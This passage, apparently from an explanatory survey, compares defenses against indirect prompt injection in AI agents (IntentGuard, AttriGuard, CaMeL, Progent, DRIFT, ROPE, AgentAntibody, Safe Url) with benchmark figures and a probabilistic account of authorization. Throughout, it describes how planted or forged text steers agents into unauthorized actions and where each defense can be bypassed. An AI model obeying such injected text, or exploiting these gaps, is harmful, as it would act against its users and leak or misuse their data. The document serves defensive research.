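An injected instruction might seem relevant to the task even though it comes from an untrusted source. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents IntentGuard, which has a model list the instructions it intends to follow and then checks where they came from.

IntentGuard writes the first words of the model's private reasoning so that the model goes on to list the instructions it intends to follow. When the model tries to stop reasoning, IntentGuard makes it revise the list. A separate program then compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input. If an instruction closely matches untrusted text, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm or masks the passage and runs the model again. It does not flag instructions that the model does not intend to follow,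 such as a professor's homework rules in an email.

On a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20b. Usefulness fell in only one of the settings tested.

However, IntentGuard looks for instructions, so it would miss the planted bill, where the only instruction came from the user. It would also raise a false alarm for every genuine entry in a to-do list. Kang and colleagues argue that the user has to mark such a list as trusted.

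He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, don't rely on the model's account of its own intentions. They test what caused an action by running the agent again:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another language model rewrites the outside text to weaken its influence while keeping its facts. It turns structured records into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says so. A stronger setting also plays down claims that some step is necessary.
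3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same past actions but the rewritten text.
4. If it proposes an equivalent call, the original call goes ahead. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks it.

The quantity behind this test is the *control effect* of the outside text on a call $c$:

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the text supplied only facts and no steering. If the two are 90% and 1%, the effect is 4.5, so the text is driving the call, whereas 90% and 80% give an effect of only 0.12. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call reappears without the steering.

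AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3-70B. The average run on Gemini took 32 seconds instead of 11. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 tries per case succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. On Gemini, the same attackers succeeded against MELON, another defense that runs the agent twice, in 82% of cases.

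The defense's weakness is that the rewriting deliberately keeps facts. A quoted reply in which Michelle permits confirmations is already a statement of fact, so it should survive the rewriting, and an agent that believes it may propose the same confirmation both times. He et al. also exclude requests that let untrusted content decide the thing the attacker wants, and removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for this and a related reason.

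### Settling the plan first

CaMeL, one of the strictest defenses, has one language model write a program from the user's request alone. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts values for the program, but it can't use tools. As Girrens and Wang explain, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against written policies before each tool call. If Michelle asks for a summary, the program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in her inbox can add one.

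Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, plans once per request and never revises the plan, even after a failed security check, because repeated revisions could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. SPA reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but its security checks cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, much as they did in the test with several requests.

Ma and colleagues describe three less rigid designs:

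- *Progent* has a language model turn the request into a policy on which tool calls to allow. A program with fixed rules enforces the policy, and the language model can update it during the task.
- *DRIFT* has a language model plan a sequence of tool calls and judge whether each later action fits the plan. It also looks for instructions that conflict with the request.
- *ROPE* tracks where each sensitive detail of a tool call came from, and blocks the call if the detail came from untrusted content instead of the user.

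### Ten defenses against an adaptive attacker

Ma and colleagues tested these four defenses and six simpler ones against AutoDojo's fixed and adaptive attacks. Among the simpler defenses, a reminder tells the agent not to follow instructions in outside text, and spotlighting puts markers around that text. The other four are filters that remove suspicious text.

The table gives AgentDojo results for an older and a newer model. "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

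| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
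| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

PIGuard looks perfect against the fixed attack, but the adaptive one gets through more than a quarter of the time on GPT-4o-mini. The four defenses that restrict actions hold up much better. CaMeL is the most secure and by far the most expensive, while Progent and ROPE keep most of the agent's usefulness. (Several of AutoDojo's researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.)

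The attack figures are probably too low, because the adaptive attacker couldn't reuse older texts even where those worked better. For Progent and DRIFT, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks against a version with a cheaper language model than the one in the final test. The usefulness figures come from 57 tasks, so one task moves them by nearly 2 percentage points.

A rough calculation shows when the strictest defenses are worth having. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that meet an attack, $s$ the reduction in attack success, $u$ the reduction in completed tasks, and $L$ the harm of a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. Leaving aside tasks that an attack disrupts, the defense pays off if

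$$a\,s\,L > (1-a)\,u$$

If one task in 1,000 faces an adaptive attack, using Progent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is worthwhile when a successful attack does more harm than about 900 completed tasks do good. For CaMeL, the figure is about 3,200. A stolen bank transfer might do enough harm to justify either defense, but an unwanted confirmation would not.

Whether a defense is worth using also depends on how well the model resists attacks without it. With no defense, the adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases. Adding DRIFT stopped one more attack out of 389 and reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

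### Why these defenses also block true evidence

The earlier formula for requests that leave something open helps explain the drawback. It depends on $d$, the probability that the user meant to leave a matter to a document. A defense that fixes the plan from the request in effect sets $d$ to zero, so the agent keeps the belief it had after reading the request. This is right for Michelle's summary. But when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, such a defense reduces the probability that the user wants a listed errand done from 94% to almost nothing, whether the entry is genuine or forged.

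The effect is clearest on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Without a defense, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.7%. With DRIFT, both completed 18.3%. With Progent, which had only slightly reduced task completion on AgentDojo, they completed 6.7% and 1.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL there because it would have required writing many new policies, and an earlier study had found that it completed no tasks.

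No design can avoid this loss completely because, as the trade-off theorem implies, a defense that can't tell a genuine instruction from a forged one has to treat them alike. But much of the loss seems to come from particular designs. ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks on GPT-4o-mini and let through 2.9% of adaptive attacks, while DRIFT completed fewer than half as many tasks and let through 7.7% of attacks. A defense that restricts only where a few sensitive details may come from leaves the agent free to learn everything else from outside text, including what to do next.

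### Learning limits the user never stated

Even a complete record of the user's request can't show a limit that the user didn't mention. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle requests for a report, and both a colleague and an outsider ask for a copy. Sending it to either fits what the user asked, but this user, without saying so, wants to approve anything that leaves the company.

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, try to learn such limits from the user's feedback. Their system keeps a small library of patterns, which they call antibodies. Each pattern describes what a piece of text tries to get the agent to do, how it does so, and how this relates to the user's goal. It also lists conditions that should hold, exceptions, and a response, such as asking the user or blocking one recipient. For each new piece of text, a language model computes a match score:

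$$C = \frac{s_i + s_m + s_g}{3}\; G$$

Each of the three $s$ terms measures, from 0 to 1, how well the text fits one part of the description. $G$ is the share of the conditions that hold, or zero if any exception applies. If the $s$ terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and half the conditions hold, the score is 0.4. The system responds if the score reaches the pattern's threshold.

When the user reports an attack that no pattern caught, the system adds one. When the user reports a false alarm, it adds an exception or raises the threshold. It removes names, accounts and web addresses from the descriptions so that the patterns also apply to new cases.

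Weng and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 200 cases like the report example. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, 99.4% of the attacks succeeded. DRIFT lowered this only to 98.8%, because the harmful action fits the stated task. MELON stopped most attacks, but the agent completed only 3.5% of the tasks. With AgentAntibody, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 99.0% of the tasks.

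This comparison favors AgentAntibody because it got feedback on its mistakes, while the other defenses had no way to learn from feedback. The benchmark also covers so few limits that a handful of patterns is enough, and a trusted program supplied facts such as whether someone belongs to a project. On AgentDyn, AgentAntibody was much more useful than DRIFT but less secure. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentAntibody completed 42.8% of tasks under attack and DRIFT completed 13.7%, but 11.7% of attacks succeeded against AgentAntibody and 3.8% against DRIFT.

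AgentAntibody let through an average of 35.0% of the first five attacks when its library started empty, and 6.1% of all 80 attacks in a series. The user therefore has to suffer and notice some successful attacks before the system learns. When the library started with a few general patterns written by volunteers, the rate over the whole series fell to 2.0%. Feedback comes too late for permissions that come up only once.

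### Limiting the harm of a successful deception

OpenAI assumes that some attacks will deceive the agent. It compares the agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's software limits how much any worker can refund rather than relying on workers to catch every lie.

One of OpenAI's examples is an email that security researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It presented the transfer of an employee's details as routine work and claimed the assistant was fully authorized to do it. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails. OpenAI says filters usually miss such attacks because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

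OpenAI looks for combinations of a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting. Reading a web page is a source, and sending information to a third party is a sink. Its Safe Url mechanism detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. This works whatever the agent believes, and the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. But OpenAI's article doesn't report how often Safe Url catches an attack or interrupts legitimate work.

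Limiting harm lowers how sure the agent needs to be before it acts, though it doesn't make the agent's belief more accurate. In the earlier example, an authorized confirmation was worth 1 and an unauthorized one did 4 units of harm, so the agent needed to be 80% sure before sending. Suppose the mail program now holds each confirmation for an hour so that Michelle can cancel it, and this reduces the average harm from 4 to 0.5. The threshold falls to $0.5/1.5$, or 33%. An agent that is 47% sure should then send the confirmation, whereas before it should have waited.

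The protection covers only harms the designers thought of. Safe Url looks for information leaving the conversation, so it wouldn't necessarily notice a payment to the wrong account or a false statement in a summary. An attacker can also stay below a refund limit and repeat the request many times. To prevent harms like these, the agent still needs an accurate belief about what its user wants.

### Does any defense estimate what the user wants?

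None of these defenses calculates a probability for each thing the user might want. Task Shield scores how much an action helps with a stated task, and AgentAntibody scores how closely a text matches a known pattern. Filters estimate whether a text is an attack. AttriGuard comes closest, but its probabilities are for what the agent will do, not what the user wants. CaMeL and ROPE enforce rules about where values may come from. In RETA, the model reasons about the user's task in words, which may involve weighing possibilities but doesn't produce a number that a developer can check.

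A defense based on theories of inference would estimate the probability that the user authorized an action and limit how much each source could change that estimate. It would start with how often this user authorizes this kind of action, then weigh each piece of text by who could have written it. It would compare the result with a threshold that depends on the possible harm.

With a 5% chance of a forger, the quoted permission was about 5.5 times as likely to appear if the user had authorized the confirmation as if they hadn't. It raised the probability that Michelle had authorized hers from 5% to 22%. For a user who authorizes confirmations 40% of the time, the same quotation raises the probability to 79%. If users can cancel messages for an hour, the agent should send the second user's confirmation without asking, unless the burden of asking is less than about a tenth of the confirmation's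 value. It shouldn't send Michelle's without asking, but it should ask her if the burden is less than 0.22 of that value. A plan fixed from the word "summarize" would rule out sending either confirmation, and an agent that took the quotation at face value would send both.

For serious actions, this defense would behave much like a strict rule. If one user in 10,000 has authorized a certain bank transfer, evidence that is 5.5 times as likely with authorization as without it raises the probability of authorization only to about 0.06%. The agent would refuse the transfer however convincing the email sounded, but could still use weaker evidence for routine work.

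The probabilities this defense needs are hard to obtain. The chance of forgery has to come from a record of who can write to each channel, because an attacker can influence any estimate a model makes from the text. Feedback like AgentAntibody's could supply the starting probabilities for common actions, but it would include little data on rare ones. Developers would also have to test the defense against adaptive attacks and measure how many genuine permissions it accepts. AutoDojo's task-completion figures reflect that acceptance rate only indirectly.
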